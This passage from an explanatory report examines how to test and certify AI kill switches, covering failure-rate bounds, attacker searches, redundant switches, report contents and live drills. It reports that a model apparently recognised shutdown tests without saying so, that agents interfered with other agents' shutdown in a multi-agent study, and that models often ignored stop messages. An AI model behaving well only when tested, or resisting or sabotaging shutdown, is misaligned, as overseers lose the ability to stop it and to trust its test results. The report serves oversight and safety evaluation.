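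These formulas cover random hardware faults. Rausand distinguishes such faults from systematic failures, which have a definite cause, such as a software error, and persist until someone changes the design or procedures. Most failures of a conceptual kill switch are systematic. A classifier doesn't wear out, but if it misclassifies content disguised in a certain way today, it will probably do so tomorrow. Engineers therefore can't look up its failure rate in a table of components and have to test it on many different cases.

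Proof tests are still useful for the equipment around the classifier. If a program had sent a plainly forbidden request daily through the route Anthropic's contractors used, it would probably have exposed the eleven-month lapse in the biological-weapons filters within a day.

### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a switch passes *n* independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* for which this chance is 5 per cent, and it is close to

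3/*n*.

A claim that the switch fails at most once in 1,000 demands therefore needs about 3,000 clean tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact number as 2,995. It takes 299 clean tests to support a claim of 1 in 100, and almost 30,000 for 1 in 10,000. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the team would need about 4,700 tests to support the claim of 1 in 1,000.

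The same rule applies to false stops. To show that a trigger meets the earlier target of at most one false stop in about 105,000 harmless sessions, a company would need around 315,000 harmless sessions with no false stops. Ordinary use produces that many sessions quickly, but someone has to check that each session the trigger stopped was really harmful.

The tests rule out only rates above the bound, and the true rate may be far below it. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, recommend combining test results with what people already know, and warn that cautious upper bounds can be counterproductive. For example, a hospital that saw no false stops in 30 trials could rule out only false-stop rates above about 10 per cent. If it planned for 10 per cent, it might reject a switch that would almost never misfire.

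*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) treats the acceptable failure rate as a decision for a public authority, since statistics can't determine it. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is an example of such a decision. The authority would set the limit before testing and certify a system only if the tests' upper bound on its failure rate did not exceed that limit. Otherwise a developer could run the tests and then choose a limit that the results meet.

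### When the rule breaks down

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the cases the switch will meet. KILLBENCH's 550 tasks are ten wordings each of 55 requests, and a switch that fails on one wording is more likely to fail on the next. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of tests by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of tests in each group and *ρ* the correlation between them. If *ρ* were 0.1, the 550 tasks would carry about as much information as 289 independent ones.

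**Attackers choose their messages.** Random testing measures how common failures are, but an attacker needs to find only one. A switch that fails on one message in 10,000 has about a 74 per cent chance of passing all of 3,000 random tests. An attacker who can try 30,000 messages has a 95 per cent chance of finding one that works, and can then use it every time.

Tests by attackers help, but Kaur points out that a hundred attempts by one expert, each building on the last, count as only one trial. Even if five independent teams all fail, the upper bound on the chance that a sixth succeeds is still 45 per cent. A failed attack is also little evidence that a switch is strong unless the team is much more likely to break a weak switch than a strong one. If a team breaks 90 per cent of weak switches and 10 per cent of strong ones, its failure cuts the odds that a switch is weak to a ninth of what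 they were. If it also breaks 85 per cent of strong ones, its failure cuts the odds only to two-thirds. Testers can estimate how often a team breaks weak switches by having it attack one that they know is weak.

**The model changes after testing.** *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework that nobody has yet validated, ties each test result to the exact model, instructions, tools and permissions in use at the time. If a result depends critically on the model, a patch to the model requires a review, a minor update requires a new test, and a major update invalidates the result. Replacing the model would invalidate a test of whether it obeys a stop message, but not a test of whether a bank rejects an agent's revoked credentials, because the model plays no part in that rejection. Many small patches may add up to a large change, and Srivastava leaves each organisation to set a limit on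 them.

Developers also change the switch when they repair a failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) therefore tracks the chance that the next output contains a kind of failure nobody has seen. A failure can be counted as a new kind if the existing repairs wouldn't prevent it. This chance measures progress during repairs better than the total count of failures does, but it too assumes that the test inputs are independent.

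**The model may recognise the test.** Lee and colleagues cite audits of Claude Mythos that found signs of the model recognising shutdown scenarios as tests without saying so in writing. If a model behaves differently whenever it detects a test, thousands of results may reveal little about how it behaves in real use. Suppose it recognises 2,700 of 3,000 tests and always complies in those. Only the other 300 then count as evidence, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent, and the testers may not know which 300 they are. Kaur makes the general argument but does not measure the effect. The problem matters most for switches that need the model to comply. Ending a process from outside works whether or not the model recognises the test, although a model that behaves well during tests may give a monitor nothing to detect.

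### Multiplying the stages

A stop succeeds only if every stage succeeds. The rates in this table are illustrative, and each applies to the runs that passed the previous stage.

| Stage | Success rate | Runs remaining out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the trigger fires | 0.95 | 950 |
| Delivery: the signal arrives | 0.90 | 855 |
| Compliance: the system halts | 0.80 | 684 |
| Timeliness: it halts before the harm | 0.90 | 616 |

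The product is 0.62, so the switch fails on 38 per cent of demands, nearly four times the maximum failure rate allowed at the weakest safety level. Perfect detection would raise the product only to 0.65, while perfect compliance would raise it to 0.77. For the switch to reach the weakest level, each of four equally reliable stages would have to succeed more than 97.4 per cent of the time.

A switch can therefore do well at one stage and still be unreliable overall. If compliance were 0.47, the average for KILLBENCH's best message, the product would fall to 0.36.

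### What a second switch adds

Suppose the company installs a second switch with the same four rates. If the two fail independently, both fail on 0.38 × 0.38, or about 15 per cent, of demands, and at least one works on the other 85 per cent. The gain is smaller if they share a cause of failure. These figures are illustrative too.

| What the two switches share | At least one works |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% |
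| The detector | 83% |
| The detector and the need for the model to comply | 73% |
| Every cause of failure | 62% |

In the third row, a model that ignores one stop signal also ignores the other, so sending two signals helps only with delivery and timing problems. A better second switch would use a different detector and end the agent's process without relying on the model to comply.

The 61508 Association's valve example shows how much shared causes of failure matter, even in well-understood equipment. A single valve fails on about 1 demand in 105. By the standard's formula, two fully independent valves would both fail on about 1 demand in 8,200. If 10 per cent of faults affect both valves, as the example assumes, the pair fails on about 1 demand in 950, and shared faults cause about nine-tenths of those failures.

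Srivastava says companies should assume that two switches may fail together until a test that impairs both shows otherwise. For the switches above, a company could then claim no more than 62 per cent for the pair. The true figure could be higher than 85 per cent if each switch tends to catch what the other misses.

A second switch also adds false stops. If either switch can halt the system, and each wrongly halts 0.1 per cent of harmless sessions, together they may halt up to 0.2 per cent. The plant in the example avoids many false stops by shutting down only if two of its three pressure sensors detect a dangerous pressure. Requiring two AI monitors to agree would also reduce false stops, but the system would then keep running if either monitor missed the danger.

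### What a test report should contain

The table sets out six things a buyer or regulator would need to know and compares them with what published studies provide.

| Item | What the report should give | Examples from published work |
|---|---|---|
| Missed stops | Failures and demands as whole numbers, for each stage and for the complete switch | Lee and colleagues and Biyani and colleagues test what happens after a signal arrives |
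| False stops | The rate on a sample of real, harmless work, and what each stop disrupted | Cunningham and colleagues report 0.05% of ordinary traffic; Lee and colleagues test legitimate tasks on one model |
| Time to halt | The typical and longest times, counted from the start of the harmful activity | OpenAI's "up to 35 seconds" starts when someone gives the instruction |
| Harm before the halt | Records copied, payments sent or files deleted | Lee and colleagues count late halts but don't measure the harm |
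| Deliberate attack | The number of separate attempts, their cost and how many succeeded | Anthropic's classifier tests give hours and attempts; AISI gives success rates for an adaptive attack |
| Who ran the test | The testers' ties to the maker, and who could withhold the results | Designers usually test their own switches; AISI is an exception |

Many studies measure part of what a buyer needs to know, but their results can't be combined. Multiplying KILLBENCH's compliance rate by another study's detection rate wouldn't give the reliability of a real switch, because the agents, tasks and models differ.

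The whole numbers matter because a percentage may not show what the testers counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which flagged 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five answers to each prompt, so the report doesn't show how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. In a preliminary review of nine such reports from leading developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of failures and an exact number of tests.

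A report should also include results from the same tests with the switch turned off, since some agents would have stopped anyway. Srivastava gives an invented example in which harm follows 12 of 40 failures without a safeguard and 1 of 80 with it. Judging by the raw rates, 30 and 1.25 per cent, the safeguard appears to prevent 96 per cent of the harm. The reduction is only 59 per cent using the upper confidence bound for the rate with the safeguard and the lower bound for the rate without it.

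A report of no false stops is uninformative if nobody looked for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to research on the side effects of medical treatments, tells reviewers who find no recorded harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied and for how long.

For the last item in the table, Srivastava grades testers by four levels of independence: the team that built or runs the system, another team under the same management, an independent department, and an outside party with no commercial stake in the result. If the possible harm is severe, the builders' own tests would not be enough. Independent testers can still design bad tests, but they have one less reason to make them easy.

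### Drills on live systems

Laboratory tests leave out the people who have to respond and many of the systems connected to the agent. A test of the model would not have measured the five-hour delay in OpenAI's response to the alert of July 19. A drill could measure such a delay. Independent testers would run a harmless mock attack on the live service without warning the staff on duty, then time each step until the testers had confirmed that every copy of the agent had stopped.

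Another reason to test the whole system is that one agent may interfere with another's shutdown. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* describes a study of 17 models in which agents did this in 38.3 per cent of runs involving several agents, compared with 8.4 per cent of control runs. These were controlled experiments, but if the same problem occurred in practice, a company that tested each agent separately would miss it.

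Politicians have begun to call for preparation and outside checks. Lieu defends his bill by saying that "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered recommendations on emergency shutdown mechanisms whose effectiveness independent bodies would continually verify. A separate Californian law, SB 813, sets up a voluntary system of independent organisations to assess AI models from January 1, according to Senator McNerney's office. Neither measure requires live drills, and no developer appears to have published the results of one.

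It is also unclear who should run these drills. The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026) reports that the security researcher Gary McGraw rejects placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, comparing it to asking cult members to report on their own cult. He would rather have regulators make companies disclose how they test. Disclosure would let outsiders criticise a drill, but they would still need access to the service to repeat it.

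Disruption is the main objection. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio tells McEachran that a switch could harm the economy if people trigger it too readily or without clear standards. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security adds that smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same few models, so a full shutdown would affect them most. A drill also carries the risks of a real stop, such as paying invoices twice after the restart.

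Cost limits how often a company can hold drills, and so limits what the drills can prove. With monthly drills, a company would need nearly two and a half years to get 29 clean results, enough to rule out a failure rate above 10 per cent. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent would take 25 years. Showing that the failure rate is low therefore requires thousands of automated tests on a copy of the system. Live drills are better suited to finding systematic faults, such as an alert that reaches nobody or a revoked credential that still works. One drill may be enough to expose such a fault.

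A drill can also be limited to part of a system. If pausing the payment service from the earlier example costs $50,000, a monthly drill on the whole service would cost $600,000 a year. Suspending a single agent each month, at $500 a time, would cost $6,000 a year and still test the alert, the decision, the stop and the restart. It wouldn't show whether the company could stop a thousand agents at once, or whether its customers could cope with a full shutdown. Like the valve test that skips the leak check, a limited drill misses some faults. The company could look for those with an occasional full shutdown, announced in advance and held at a quiet hour.
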